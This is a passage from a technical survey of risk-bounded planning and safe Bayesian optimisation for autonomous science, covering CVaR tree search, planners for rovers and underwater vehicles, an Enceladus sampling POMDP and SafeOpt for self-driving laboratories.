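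The guarantee is that the true CVaR is probably no more than a small tolerance above the limit. It applies only if the estimated CVaR is within the limit and the search has visited every internal point in the tree often enough. For example, the paper's formula requires about 148,000 visits to each point when costs are between 0 and 1 at each step, the limit is on the worst 10% of outcomes, the tolerance is 0.1 and the confidence level is 95%.

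A second version, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin that shrinks as the search visits a state more often. Its guarantee depends on a constant, $\varepsilon_0$, that describes how wrong the model might be. After a long search, the guaranteed probability of meeting the limit is about 73% if $\varepsilon_0$ is 1 and 98% if it is 1.5, but a larger constant makes the planner more cautious. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating $\varepsilon_0$ by comparing simulated runs with real ones, but a team exploring somewhere new can't do this in advance.

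CVaR-MCTS and W-MCTS both assume an observable state. In a motorway simulator, the CVaR for the worst 10% of outcomes was 0.70 with plain tree search, 0.30 with CVaR-MCTS and 0.24 with W-MCTS. Rewards rose from 0.41 with plain tree search to 0.76 with CVaR-MCTS and 0.84 with W-MCTS.

The September 2026 planner from Pariente and Indelman does handle a hidden state, but it applies CVaR only to the immediate cost. Its main guarantee concerns the accuracy of its calculated values and doesn't limit the probability of an accident.

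Even that guarantee is loose for realistic searches. With five actions, a horizon of five further steps and 1,000 sampled outcomes for every action, the sampling error could still be 2.1 times the full range of one step's cost at 95% confidence. The tree would contain about $3 \times 10^{18}$ beliefs. Representing the belief with a finite number of sampled states adds further error. The proof covers methods that sample a fixed number of outcomes, and Pariente and Indelman leave its extension to tree search for future work.

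Tests of the idea used two tree-search planners and 500 simulated episodes per setting. One task had danger zones that gave a reward of +10 nine times out of ten and −90 otherwise. The average reward is zero, so an ordinary planner gains nothing on average by avoiding them. With the new cost, one planner's average number of steps in the danger zones fell from 4.03 to 0.04, and the planner still reached the goal in every episode.

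Caution reduced performance more in a task where the agent had to push an object past an obstacle. Collisions fell from 2.79 to 1.66 per episode, but the agent reached the goal in only 33% of episodes, down from 64%. Pariente and Indelman attribute the lower success rate to the chosen risk level, since the agent had to go near the obstacle to make progress. They also warn that the method can underestimate the risk of a whole mission when harmful outcomes at different steps are strongly related, as they would be for repeated batches of one unstable mixture.

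*Beyond Expected Values* (October 2026) presents two planners that store the distribution of results for each action instead of a single average. They choose actions by sampling from that distribution and calculating a CVaR score, which is the average of the worst outcomes. The evaluation reports both CVaR and the number of catastrophic events. Operators need both because a planner can improve its CVaR without making catastrophic events rarer.

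### Other guarantees from 2026

*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that learns a policy under an expected-cost constraint and remembers only a fixed number of recent actions and observations. The paper proves the first bounds on both how much reward the agent loses and how far it exceeds the cost limit after a finite amount of learning. The bounds allow some violation, and the part caused by limited memory shrinks geometrically as the memory gets longer.

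The proof assumes filter stability, which roughly means that old information gradually stops mattering. This assumption may suit a vehicle tracking a moving plume, but it suits a laboratory less well when one early test identifies a lasting hazard. If a calorimetry test flagged a mixture as hazardous 20 steps ago and the agent remembers only the last ten, it may treat the mixture as untested.

For vehicles whose movements are hard to model, *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) adds a margin around the planned path. Conformal prediction sets the margin from errors measured on earlier examples. With a 95% target, the vehicle's actual path should stay within the margin at every time step in at least 95% of cases. The planner keeps the planned path at least the width of the margin away from obstacles.

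The margin can rule out every route, leaving the vehicle without a plan even though a safe one may exist. The evaluation therefore reports how often the planner finds a route as well as how often the vehicle stays within the margin. The 95% is an average over problems drawn from the same distribution as the earlier examples, so it is not guaranteed to hold when a vehicle trained in calm water first meets a strong current.

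## Choosing field measurements for what they teach

The planners described so far maximise a reward that has already been given a numerical value. Underwater vehicles and rovers are usually sent to answer a scientific question, so their designers need a reward that reflects how much an observation would help answer it. The usual choice is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the question from making that observation.

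### Calculating information gain

Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is greatest when both answers are equally likely, and it is zero when the answer is certain. Entropy puts a number on it. If the probability of "yes" is $p$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and the toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Information gain is the entropy before the observation minus the average entropy after it:

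$$IG = H(p) - \sum_o P(o)\,H(p_o)$$

where $p_o$ is the probability of "yes" after observation $o$.

Suppose a rover is checking whether a rock contains chlorite, a mineral that often forms where hot water has altered rock. The rover starts with an initial probability of 20% that it does. From a distance, its spectrometer reports chlorite for 80% of the rocks that contain it and 10% of those that don't.

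| | How often | Probability of chlorite | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reading | | 20% | 0.50 |
| Chlorite reported | 24% | 67% | 0.64 |
| No chlorite reported | 76% | 5% | 0.21 |

The average entropy after the reading is 0.31 nats, so the information gain is 0.19 nats. A report of chlorite leaves the rover less certain than it was, because it turns a fairly confident "no" into a weak "yes". The average gain is still positive because the other result is more common and leaves the rover more certain.

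For a field modelled by a Gaussian process, the information gain from one noisy measurement is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+\sigma^2/\sigma_n^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the model's standard deviation at that place and $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the sensor's error. If $\sigma$ is 10 and $\sigma_n$ is 5, the gain is 0.80 nats. If an earlier measurement nearby has reduced $\sigma$ to 6, the gain is 0.45 nats, so an agent that maximises information spreads its measurements out.

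That formula doesn't include the measured values, so if the kernel is fixed, the agent can work out the most informative route before it leaves. But a vehicle looking for high concentrations has to adapt its route along the way, because each reading changes where it expects the high values to be.

Information gain also depends on which question the designer chooses. *Query-Driven Adaptive Sampling* (Ayton, 2022) presents a language in which scientists can state a specific question and a tree search that plans measurements to answer it. In simulated searches for hydrocarbon seeps and for a way out of a fire, this approach worked better than maximising information about every variable in the model. An agent that tries to learn everything can spend much of its time on facts irrelevant to the question.

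### Steps that teach nothing by themselves

A simple agent takes the available action with the highest information gain per unit of resources used. *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) shows that this can fail badly when the useful measurement needs preparation. For example, building a microscope reveals nothing about a cell but makes new observations possible. A rover might similarly have to grind away the weathered surface of a rock before its instruments can measure the interior.

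Suppose an agent must answer a yes-or-no question with 95% confidence. It could repeat a weak test that uses 1 unit of resources and is right 51% of the time, which would take about 3,300 repetitions on average. It could instead build two tools, the second of which requires the first, using 3 units each, and then make an exact measurement using 1 unit, for a total of 7 units. The first weak test yields about 0.0002 nats of information, and building the first tool yields none. An agent that compares only these immediate gains chooses the weak test every time.

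Looking further ahead helps only if the agent looks far enough to include the exact measurement, which here means three actions. Hassoon and Dredze prove that no fixed lookahead is always enough. For any lookahead and any multiple, such as 10 or 1,000, there is a problem with a slightly longer chain of tools in which the agent's cost is at least that multiple of the lowest possible cost.

Their own planner, CG-Plan, estimates the whole remaining cost of answering the question. It finds the set of missing tools with the lowest cost and adds that cost to the cost of the measurements those tools would allow. It builds the tools only if the total is lower than the cost of answering the question directly.

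Hassoon and Dredze tested CG-Plan on simulated logic circuits whose inner parts an agent could measure properly only after building two tools. Each tool used 3 units of a 30-unit budget. CG-Plan found the right answer in all 100 circuits, using 9.2 units on average. The agent that maximised immediate information per unit used never built a tool and never reached the required confidence.

The planner needs both halves of the estimate. When the estimate left out the cost of the tools, the planner built nothing and failed in all 20 trials. When it left out the cost of the measurements, the planner built both tools every time, then spent the rest of its budget on readings that gave it almost no information. An agent that took one action in ten at random reached the answer when given ten times the budget, but it spent 11 to 19 times as much as CG-Plan.

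The simple rule succeeded every time, and cost less than building, when the outer parts of the circuit revealed enough about the inner parts. Hassoon and Dredze constructed their circuits to show the effect, and they say the tests don't establish how common such problems are in real science.

Ordinary tree search can also find the right plan. It needed about 300 simulations per decision for a chain of two tools and 3,000 for a chain of five. It succeeded because its model included what each tool would make possible, so a field team has to model the preparatory steps whichever planner it uses. The team would also have to add a separate limit on failure, because CG-Plan minimises a single objective in which risk is at most one term.

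### Taking risks for better readings

High readings are often in places that are dangerous to sample. An underwater vehicle may find the strongest chemical signal beside a rock wall, where a current could push it into a collision. Ayton, Williams and Camilli (2019) planned for such a vehicle in *Measurement Maximizing Adaptive Sampling with Risk Bounding Functions*. They assume that disturbances have no maximum size, so no safety margin can completely rule out a collision. They instead use a risk bounding function, which sets a limit on the probability of failure that rises with the expected reward.

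The readings are continuous, so the planner can't list what the vehicle will do after each one. Vulcan's guarantee covers only the histories that the search has explored. Ayton and colleagues solve a series of approximate planning problems and replan so that the vehicle's actual policy stays within the limit, even after readings that the search never simulated. The search can stop when time runs out and still return actions that satisfy the limit. As far as Ayton and colleagues knew, nobody had enforced a limit on the probability of failure in this kind of adaptive sampling before.

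Tests of the planner used real maps of the seabed and simulated measurements. The vehicle took dangerous actions only when the expected reward justified them, and its failure rate stayed within the permitted bounds in repeated random simulations. The maps made the obstacles realistic, but because the disturbances were simulated, the tests can't show whether the assumed currents match those in the sea.

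The method works well only if it predicts readings accurately, so Ayton's thesis also includes work aimed at improving those predictions. Experts can build what they know, such as which quantities influence which others, into a Gaussian process. On geographic data, the resulting models were more accurate than existing Gaussian process methods.

### Trials at sea

Ayton and Camilli also took part in a trial off Costa Rica in December 2018. Vrolijk, Summa and colleagues describe the search for cold seeps in *Using a Ladder of Seeps With Computer Decision Processes*. Cold seeps are places where fluids leak from the sea floor with little heat. The team most wanted to find seeps fed from the boundary between two tectonic plates, because those fluids can help explain earthquakes.

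A planner called Spock chose many of the targets. It described each candidate site by its features, such as mounds, pockmarks, steep slopes, strong sonar echoes and plumes of bubbles. It used an earlier survey of 112 candidate sites to estimate the probability of a seep for each combination of features, then updated the estimates as the dives produced results.

Spock gave better scores to sites that were likely to have a seep and to sites that would improve its estimates. If it had visited only the most promising sites, it would have learned little about unusual ones. Pockmarks, for instance, were rare in the area, so their connection with seeps was uncertain. Balancing these two goals is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, where a gambler has to balance playing the best machine so far against trying the others.

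Spock then searched for the route with the highest total score that the vehicle could complete in the time allotted. Each dive visited 2 to 10 of the 10 to 40 sites within reach. Spock helped plan five dives by a remotely operated vehicle and two missions by an underwater glider. It could turn new sonar data into a list of targets in as little as two hours, faster than analysis by hand, and scientists checked that the targets made sense. Chemical analysis after the cruise supported the method's usefulness for finding seeps with deep sources.

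Vrolijk and colleagues count the loss of a vehicle among the possible costs of exploration. However, their score rewards only finding seeps and gaining information, and their route calculation limits dive length.

In 2019, a version of the Spock planner helped explore Kolumbo, an active submarine volcano near the Greek island of Santorini. The planner chose which sites a vehicle called Nereid Under Ice would visit, and the vehicle collected sediment with its robotic arm. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) calls this the first known autonomous robotic sample from the ocean.

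The volcano's rock walls can be hundreds of feet high. In WHOI's *Spock versus the volcano*, Camilli describes the dive as "not far from a suicide mission for most ocean robots". According to WHOI's *Three ocean robots that plunge into active volcanoes*, human pilots still had to watch the direction of the current to keep a clear view.

*Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (2026) also uses tree search, in this case to plan routes on real glider missions while allowing for uncertainty about the environment. Its planner doesn't choose what to measure. Taken together, the trials are good evidence that a planner can pick useful sites on a working expedition, but the evidence that a vehicle can keep its probability of failure within a stated limit while doing so still comes from simulation.

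### Choosing craters during a flyby

A spacecraft that flies past an asteroid has one chance to take its pictures. Traditionally, scientists choose the measurements for such an encounter, and engineers separately try to support them at an acceptable risk. Ayton, Reeves and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Information-Driven and Risk-Bounded Autonomy for Adaptive Science and Exploration*, argue that this separation leads to repeated redesigns and overcautious plans that return less science. Their system, Enterprise, plans the science and engineering together.

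Researchers at MIT and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) demonstrated Enterprise on a simulated flyby of the asteroid 24 Themis. A small scout passes the asteroid first and sends pictures to the main spacecraft. Software on the main spacecraft finds the craters in those pictures, chooses which ones to photograph in more detail, and plans an order in which the swivelling camera can reach them.

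Enterprise picks craters that cover as wide a range of characteristics as possible. Scientists would learn less from ten similar craters than from ten different ones, however interesting the similar ones looked. The best set also depends on the hardware. When JPL lowered the simulated camera's maximum turning speed, Enterprise chose different craters but still maximised the range they covered.

The main risk in the simulation is missing important science. The spacecraft doesn't know exactly where its camera is pointing, and *Information-Driven and Risk-Bounded Autonomy for Adaptive Science and Exploration* (Ingham, Rahmani and colleagues, 2022) notes that this uncertainty matters more when the camera views a crater at a steep slant. If a crater is worth 10 points and the camera has a 60% chance of capturing it, the attempt is worth 6 points on average. A crater worth 8 points with a 90% chance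 of capture is a better target because it averages 7.2. The researchers developed three alternative risk models for the mission.

If the camera misses a crater, Enterprise quickly replans the remaining observations to get as much information from them as it can. For example, a crater similar to the missed one might have added little information before, but could now be the best substitute. Enterprise doesn't wait for new instructions from Earth because the flyby would be over before they arrived.

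Ingham and colleagues forecast that this kind of autonomy could cut the time a spacecraft takes to respond to unexpected events, perhaps by a factor of ten. The published project summaries describe successful demonstrations, but they don't give a failure rate or compare the scientific return with that of a human-made plan.

### Sharing a scarce sample

Unlike taking a picture, testing a sample usually destroys part of it. Kim, Warner and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Adaptive Science Operations in Deep Space Missions Using Offline Belief State Planning* for the Enceladus Orbilander, a proposed NASA mission that would look for life in ice from Enceladus's plumes. Messages to Earth would take over an hour, and some signs of life can degrade within hours or days of sampling, so the spacecraft would need to choose some of the tests itself.

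The Orbilander would carry two mass spectrometers, an organic analyser, an array of electrochemical sensors, a microscope and a nanopore sequencer. The sequencer needs 89% of a full sample chamber and the other five instruments together need 13%, so running all six takes slightly more than a full chamber. In the slower of two simulated cases, the chamber gains about 3% of its capacity at each step. At that rate, the spacecraft needs about five steps to collect enough for the other five instruments and about 34 to fill the chamber.

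Kim and colleagues modelled the choice as a POMDP in which the hidden state is whether the sample contains anything biological. At each step, the spacecraft can run an instrument, collect more ice, or declare that it has or hasn't found life. The planner combines the evidence using a Bayesian network, a diagram of how probabilities depend on each other. In the network, life directly affects the presence of cell membranes and the variety of amino acids, but it affects acidity only indirectly, so acidity is weaker evidence.

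A solver called SARSOP works out the policy before launch. The result is a table that gives an action for each combination of belief and remaining sample, so engineers can inspect the spacecraft's decisions in advance. Kim and colleagues compared two such policies with the mission's fixed procedure, which fills the chamber, runs every instrument in order and then checks whether the probability of life has passed a threshold. The error rates came from 10,000 simulated runs of 200 steps for each policy:

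| | Life missed, slow collection | False report of life, slow collection | Life missed, fast collection | False report of life, fast collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring policy | 31.7% | 31.9% | 12.9% | 18.6% |
| More cautious policy | 59.4% | 59.3% | 17.5% | 17.0% |
| Fixed procedure | 72.4% | 68.9% | 42.1% | 43.3% |

Kim and colleagues describe the improvement as almost 40%, meaning percentage points. In relative terms, the best policy cut errors by more than half when ice collected slowly.

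The fixed procedure is a weak baseline, though. When ice collected slowly, it did worse than a coin toss, which would have error rates of 50%. Kim and colleagues blame its rigid cycle of filling and testing, which missed chances to detect life. Running out of time may also have contributed, since its errors fell sharply when the ice collected faster.

The best-scoring policy often declares a result after using only a few instruments, even when plenty of sample is left, which many scientists would dislike. Kim and colleagues find this unintuitive and suggest that the policy benefits from deciding quickly and keeping little sample in storage.

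The reward partly explains this. The agent loses $\lambda$ points for a wrong declaration, and it loses $1-\lambda$ points multiplied by the fraction of the chamber an instrument uses each time it runs one. The best-scoring policy has a $\lambda$ of 0.72, so it loses 0.72 points for a mistake and about 0.25 for running the sequencer. Even a perfect test can't save more than the expected loss from a mistake, so the sequencer can be worth using only if the probability of life is between about 35% and 65%. The cautious policy has a $\lambda$ of 0.935, which widens the range to between 6% and 94%.

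The model's treatment of collection may also favour early decisions. In Kim and colleagues' model, each collection step randomly redraws whether the sample contains life, so waiting for a fuller chamber can turn a sample with life into one without it. What the spacecraft learned about the old sample then no longer applies. Adding ice to a real chamber wouldn't remove the cells already in it, so waiting might be more useful on Enceladus than in the simulation.

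The study includes penalties and resource limits but no chance constraint. The spacecraft can't run an instrument without enough sample, but nothing caps the probability of a false report of life. If scientists wanted that probability below 5%, they would have to adjust the penalties by trial and error. Changing $\lambda$ wouldn't let them trade false reports for missed detections, because the reward treats both errors equally. The study leaves limits on power and computer memory for future work, and the mission would have to meet the contamination limit for Enceladus separately.

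All the error rates also assume that the network is right. Nobody has measured signs of life on an icy moon, so Kim and colleagues based the probabilities on the astrobiology literature. They generated the test samples from a more detailed version of the same network. The results show how well each policy uses the assumed evidence but can't show how often the Orbilander would be wrong about real ice.

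### Planning over minerals instead of spectra

Kim and colleagues kept their problem manageable by sorting readings into groups. Grouping is harder for a rover with a spectrometer, which measures reflected light at many wavelengths. An ordinary tree search may create a separate branch for every simulated spectrum, even when the spectra differ only by noise and indicate the same mineral.

In *POMDPs for Autonomous Science Exploration*, Guirguis, Wallace and colleagues (2026) avoid this with a planner called SHM-POMDP. SHM stands for Science Hypothesis Map, a model that links a scientific question to the minerals that would help answer it, and those minerals to the spectra they produce. The planner branches on the mineral the rover would infer from a spectrum. With five possible minerals, three readings create at most 125 branches for each sequence of actions, no matter how many wavelengths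 the instrument measures.

The planner gives each branch a probability, so the plan keeps the uncertainty about an ambiguous rock. To simplify, it uses one typical spectrum for each simulated situation. After a real measurement, the rover updates its belief with the full spectrum, so the simplification affects which action the rover chooses but not what it learns from the measurement.

Guirguis and colleagues first compared SHM-POMDP with a planner that branched on raw readings. A simulated rover had to find valuable rocks on a grid. In the largest problem, with 15 rocks and 50 numbers in each reading, SHM-POMDP took 4.57 seconds per step, 33% less than the other planner's 6.81. Its average reward was 18.6% higher, at 3.31 compared with 2.79, but the 95% margin of error on each average was about 1.6, so the time saving is the clearer result. With only five numbers in each reading, the two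 planners were about equally fast.

The second test used real spectra and mineral maps from Cuprite Hills, a mining district in Nevada. The simulated rover had to cross a square kilometre with ten rocks on it, learning as much as possible about which ones contained chlorite:

| Planner | Information gained (nats) | Path length (grid cells) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.16 | 30.8 |
| Greedy, most informative neighbouring cell | 0.24 | 19.1 |
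| pSPIEL, a planner that looks further ahead | 0.31 | 30.3 |
| SHM-POMDP | 0.76 | 31.8 |
| pSPIEL with the true mineral map | 0.94 | 30.8 |

SHM-POMDP learned two and a half times as much as the best competing method that started with the same information. It also reached 80% of the score of a planner that chose its route using the true map. When a spectrum was ambiguous, the rover could make a detour to take another reading.

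The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of planning over minerals. The rival planners followed fixed routes and reduced each spectrum to a single mineral label, while SHM-POMDP replanned after every reading and tracked its uncertainty. Any planner that did both might have closed much of the gap.

The absolute gain was also modest. Each rock started with a 20% chance of containing chlorite, or 0.50 nats of uncertainty. A gain of 0.76 nats is enough to determine whether chlorite is present in about one and a half of the ten rocks, and even the planner with the true map gained too little for two. Both tests count movement against the rover, and the Cuprite test also limits how far it can travel. Neither test includes the possibility that the rover gets stuck or breaks down, so a planner for a real rover would have to account for those failures and limit their probability.

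### What rovers on Mars do

Mars rovers already make some scientific decisions without waiting for instructions from Earth. Perseverance, NASA's Mars 2020 rover, has driven itself and selected targets. Software called AEGIS picks out rocks in a rover's images for closer study, and PIXL, an X-ray instrument on Perseverance's arm, can adjust its measurements based on what it finds. Guirguis and colleagues point out that both systems respond only to current observations. Neither plans a series of future measurements under uncertainty, whereas SHM-POMDP does so when it takes a detour to resolve an ambiguous spectrum.

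Slow computers are one obstacle to onboard planning. *Onboard Scheduling and Execution for an Autonomous Europa Lander Mission* gives the speed of the Mars 2020 rover's processor as 200 to 300 million instructions per second, compared with over 300,000 million for a 2016 desktop chip. The rover's scheduling software gets only part of that capacity, so it runs several thousand times slower than it would on a typical laptop.

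Guirguis and colleagues designed SHM-POMDP with flight computers in mind but timed it on a laptop. If it ran 3,000 times slower on a flight computer, a step would take almost four hours in their largest grid problem and about 12 minutes in the smallest. A rover that makes a few decisions a day could perhaps tolerate such delays, but a spacecraft passing an asteroid could not.

The Orbilander's precomputed table avoids the problem because looking up an action takes almost no computing. But the policy is fixed at launch, so if the ice differed from the assumed network, the spacecraft would keep following the old table until engineers on Earth noticed and sent a new one.

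## Choosing laboratory experiments when the safe range is unknown

A laboratory can refit its model after every run, so it doesn't need a policy fixed in advance like the Orbilander's. Most self-driving laboratories choose one experiment at a time by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a probabilistic model to the results so far and uses it to rank the candidates for the next run. The basic ranking doesn't include risk, so a designer has to add safety limits, which is hard when nobody knows beforehand which settings would break them.

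### Ranking the next experiment

The model is usually a Gaussian process. An acquisition function turns its predicted value and standard deviation at each setting into a score. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, describe expected improvement as the standard starting point. It is the average amount by which a new run would beat the best result so far, with a run that fails to beat it counting as zero:

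$$EI = (\mu - y_{\text{best}})\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - y_{\text{best}}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the predicted value and its standard deviation, $y_{\text{best}}$ is the best result so far, and $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal curve.

In the earlier yield example, a run at 60 °C gave 60%. The model then predicted 58% at 65 °C, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and about 50% at 120 °C, with a standard deviation of 10. The expected improvement is 1.5 points at 65 °C and 0.8 at 120 °C. Both values are positive, even though both predictions are below 60%, because either run might yield more than 60%. The agent runs the reaction at 65 °C, adds the result to its data, refits the model and recalculates the expected improvement for every setting.

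Another common score, the upper confidence bound, is $\mu + \kappa\sigma$. With $\kappa = 1$, the agent again chooses 65 °C over 120 °C, by 64 to 60. Raising $\kappa$ to 3 gives more weight to uncertainty, so the agent chooses 120 °C, by 80 to 76.

Wakabayashi and Otsuka give the example of growing carbon nanotubes from hot gas. The software varied the temperature, the amount of water vapour and the pressures of two gases, and instruments measured the growth rate during each run. The software found conditions for fast growth within about 100 experiments.

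### Costs, failed runs and known limits

Some experiments take more time or money than others, and a simple correction divides each score by the amount used. If the reaction takes six hours at 65 °C and two hours at 120 °C, the expected improvement per hour is 0.25 points at 65 °C and 0.42 at 120 °C, so the agent now chooses the hotter run. This score does not account for any additional danger from the hotter run.

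Failed runs need different treatment, because a synthesis that produces nothing useful gives the model no result to learn from. If the software discards the run, the agent may propose almost the same conditions again. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a remedy called floor padding, which assigns a failed run the worst valid result seen so far. In simulated tests, this found good settings faster than a version that also predicted which runs would fail. The second version was more cautious, which can slow the search when the best settings lie close to ones that fail. In the laboratory, floor padding helped researchers grow films of strontium ruthenate, a magnetic oxide. After only 35 runs, they had films that conducted better than any previously reported under the same kind of strain.

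However, a missing result doesn't always mean the experiment was bad. If the instrument failed, the agent should repeat the measurement. Otherwise it could learn to avoid a good setting. An air leak in the Argonne study similarly made good solvents look bad.

Known limits are the easiest to include because the software can remove forbidden settings before scoring the rest. *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications* (2022) gives the example of a solvent's boiling point, which might limit an experiment to 100 °C in water but 66 °C in tetrahydrofuran. The software therefore has to check the solvent and temperature together. The live experiments in *A framework for fully autonomous design of materials via multiobjective optimization* (2023) used simpler bounds. A flow reactor, which pumps reagents continuously through a tube, completed 41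 experiments between 40 and 150 °C, with reaction times of one to five minutes.

Equipment can enforce known limits independently of the optimiser. In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) let a language-model agent supervise a flow-chemistry campaign that raised the yield from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments. The platform rejected conditions outside its current limits, and a technician had to certify the layout of the vials before any chemistry began.

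### Cheap measurements before costly ones

Many laboratory processes have several stages, and a sample may show signs of promise or failure long before the final test. A perovskite solar cell, for example, has several layers, but nobody can measure its efficiency until the whole device is finished. Standard Bayesian optimisation treats the process as a single step and runs every stage in each experiment.

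*Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (Torresi and Friederich, 2025) describes an agent that can pause work on a sample partway and return to it later. One Gaussian process predicts the intermediate measurement from the first-stage settings, and another predicts the final result from that measurement and the second-stage settings. The software draws many possible intermediate results from the first model and feeds them into the second, so the final prediction includes the uncertainty from both stages.

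The agent also keeps an inventory of part-finished samples. In each round, it either starts a new sample or continues a stored one, whichever has the highest expected improvement. If a sample gives a poor intermediate result, the agent can therefore set it aside without running the later stages.

Torresi and Friederich first tested the method on artificial two-stage problems, with nine combinations of easy and hard stages. It beat standard Bayesian optimisation in all nine, and it also beat a competing method that used the intermediate measurements but had to finish every sample. The advantage grew when the second stage cost ten times as much as the first. In a three-stage problem where the agent could see only half of each intermediate result, standard optimisation and the competing method did no better than random search, while the new method remained much more efficient.

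They then used stored data on real molecules:

| Property to optimise | Cheap first measurement | Cost of first stage relative to second |
|---|---|---|
| Two electron energy levels (separate tasks) | A faster quantum calculation | About 1/10 |
| Solubility in water | A formula for how the molecule divides between oil and water | Practically zero |
| Energy released or absorbed on dissolving | A molecular simulation | About 1/50 |

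For energy levels and solubility, the multi-stage method found a molecule in the top 1% using half the budget of standard optimisation. It also beat the other methods on the dissolving task, but by a smaller margin.

Surprisingly, the method generally worked better when its score treated every stage as equally expensive than when it divided by the true costs. Torresi and Friederich suggest that assuming equal costs keeps the agent from favoring short-term savings over information and good final results. A laboratory can reasonably try dividing by cost, but it should compare the results with those from a score that leaves costs out.

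Because these tests used stored results, no sample could spoil in the inventory and no reaction could go wrong. Stopping work on a sample early could also reduce danger if the hazardous step comes last, as when a calorimetry test precedes a large batch. But the method's score includes only improvement, so a laboratory would need to add a safety limit.

### Limits that an experiment may break

When the safe range of settings is unknown, the agent needs a second model that predicts whether each setting will stay within the limit. Suppose an agent is looking for the reagent addition rate that gives the highest yield, and the mixture must not exceed 80 °C. At 3 mL per minute, the second model predicts a peak of 74 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C, which means an 88% chance of staying below the limit.

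A common method multiplies the expected improvement by the chance of staying below the temperature limit, here 80 °C. Suppose a flow rate of 3 mL per minute has an expected improvement of 4 points and an 88% chance of staying below the limit, for an adjusted score of about 3.5. A rate of 2 mL per minute has a 99% chance but an expected improvement of only 2 points, so its score is about 2. The agent chooses the faster rate and accepts a 12% chance of overheating.

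Risking overheating is sensible if it only discolours the product, since the laboratory loses one batch and the agent learns where the limit is. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a campaign of this kind that maximised the growth rate of silicon films while keeping five measures of film quality within acceptable ranges. A film outside those ranges is disappointing but harms nobody.

If overheating could start a runaway reaction, the agent should not accept a 12% chance of it, however promising the yield. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for robots. A few crashes may be acceptable if they only spoil a run, because bolder exploration can find better settings. But if a crash could destroy the robot, the agent needs a method that, with high probability, avoids every safety violation.

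### Expanding outwards from safe settings

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known method for limits that an experiment must not break. Its algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from at least one setting already known to be safe. It runs experiments only at settings in a safe set, and it adds a setting to that set only if even its model's pessimistic prediction there is within the limit.

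Suppose the pessimistic prediction is the predicted peak temperature plus two standard deviations, and the agent already knows that 1 mL per minute is safe. The next two rates look like this:

| | Predicted peak | Standard deviation | Pessimistic bound | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mL per minute | 70 °C | 4 °C | 78 °C | Yes |
| 3 mL per minute, before the run at 2 | 74 °C | 5 °C | 84 °C | No |
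| 3 mL per minute, after the run at 2 | 73 °C | 3 °C | 79 °C | Yes |

The agent runs the reaction at 2 mL per minute and measures a peak of 69 °C, with negligible error. If the model assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the peak temperatures at the two rates, this reading lowers the prediction at 3 mL per minute from 74 to 73 °C and its standard deviation from 5 to 3 °C. The agent is then allowed to use the faster rate, even though no one has tried it. If the reading had been 72 °C, the new upper bound would have been 82 °C and the agent would still not have been allowed to use that rate.

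SafeOpt chooses the next run from two groups of safe settings: those that might still be the best, and those, usually near the edge of the safe set, where a good reading could enlarge the set. It runs the most uncertain setting across both groups. A simpler rule that always runs the most promising safe setting can get stuck, because it may skip a low-yield setting at the edge whose result would expand the safe set to include much better ones.

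The original algorithm judges new settings by the steepest slope that the curve could have. For a temperature limit, it opens a new setting $x'$ if some safe setting $x$ satisfies

$$u(x) + L\,d(x, x') \le 80$$

where $u(x)$ is the pessimistic bound at $x$, $L$ is the maximum slope and $d$ is the distance between the settings. Sui and colleagues note that the model's own bound at the new setting can do the job instead, as in the example. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adopted that simpler rule for tuning small drones.

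The original SafeOpt also uses one quantity as both the goal and the limit. For example, it can seek the highest comfort score in a medical treatment while keeping the score at or above a minimum. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends it to limits on quantities other than the goal, which the yield and temperature example needs. The version in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) first enlarges the safe set, then searches inside it for the best setting. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) chooses runs by how much they would reveal about the safety of new settings or the best value within the safe set.

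### What the theorem guarantees

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every run stays within the limit and the agent eventually recommends a setting almost as good as the best one it can reach safely. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- the starting settings really are safe;
- the curve is never steeper than a known slope $L$;
- the squared norm of the curve, a measure of how large and how wiggly it is relative to the kernel, is at most a known number $B$;
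- measurement errors average zero and never exceed a known size.

The agent tries only settings it can reach safely, so it never crosses a band of dangerous settings, even if a better yield lies beyond it.

The probability $\delta$ covers the whole campaign, however many runs it has, as a limit on total risk requires. Unlike execution risk, it covers only random error in the measurements. The curve is fixed, and if it breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, the theorem no longer applies.

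The guarantee also needs a much wider margin than two standard deviations. A two-deviation bound leaves up to a 2.3% chance of exceeding the limit at each setting, so 20 independent runs at that level would have a 37% chance of at least one violation. In the theorem, the margin is $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations, with

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)$$

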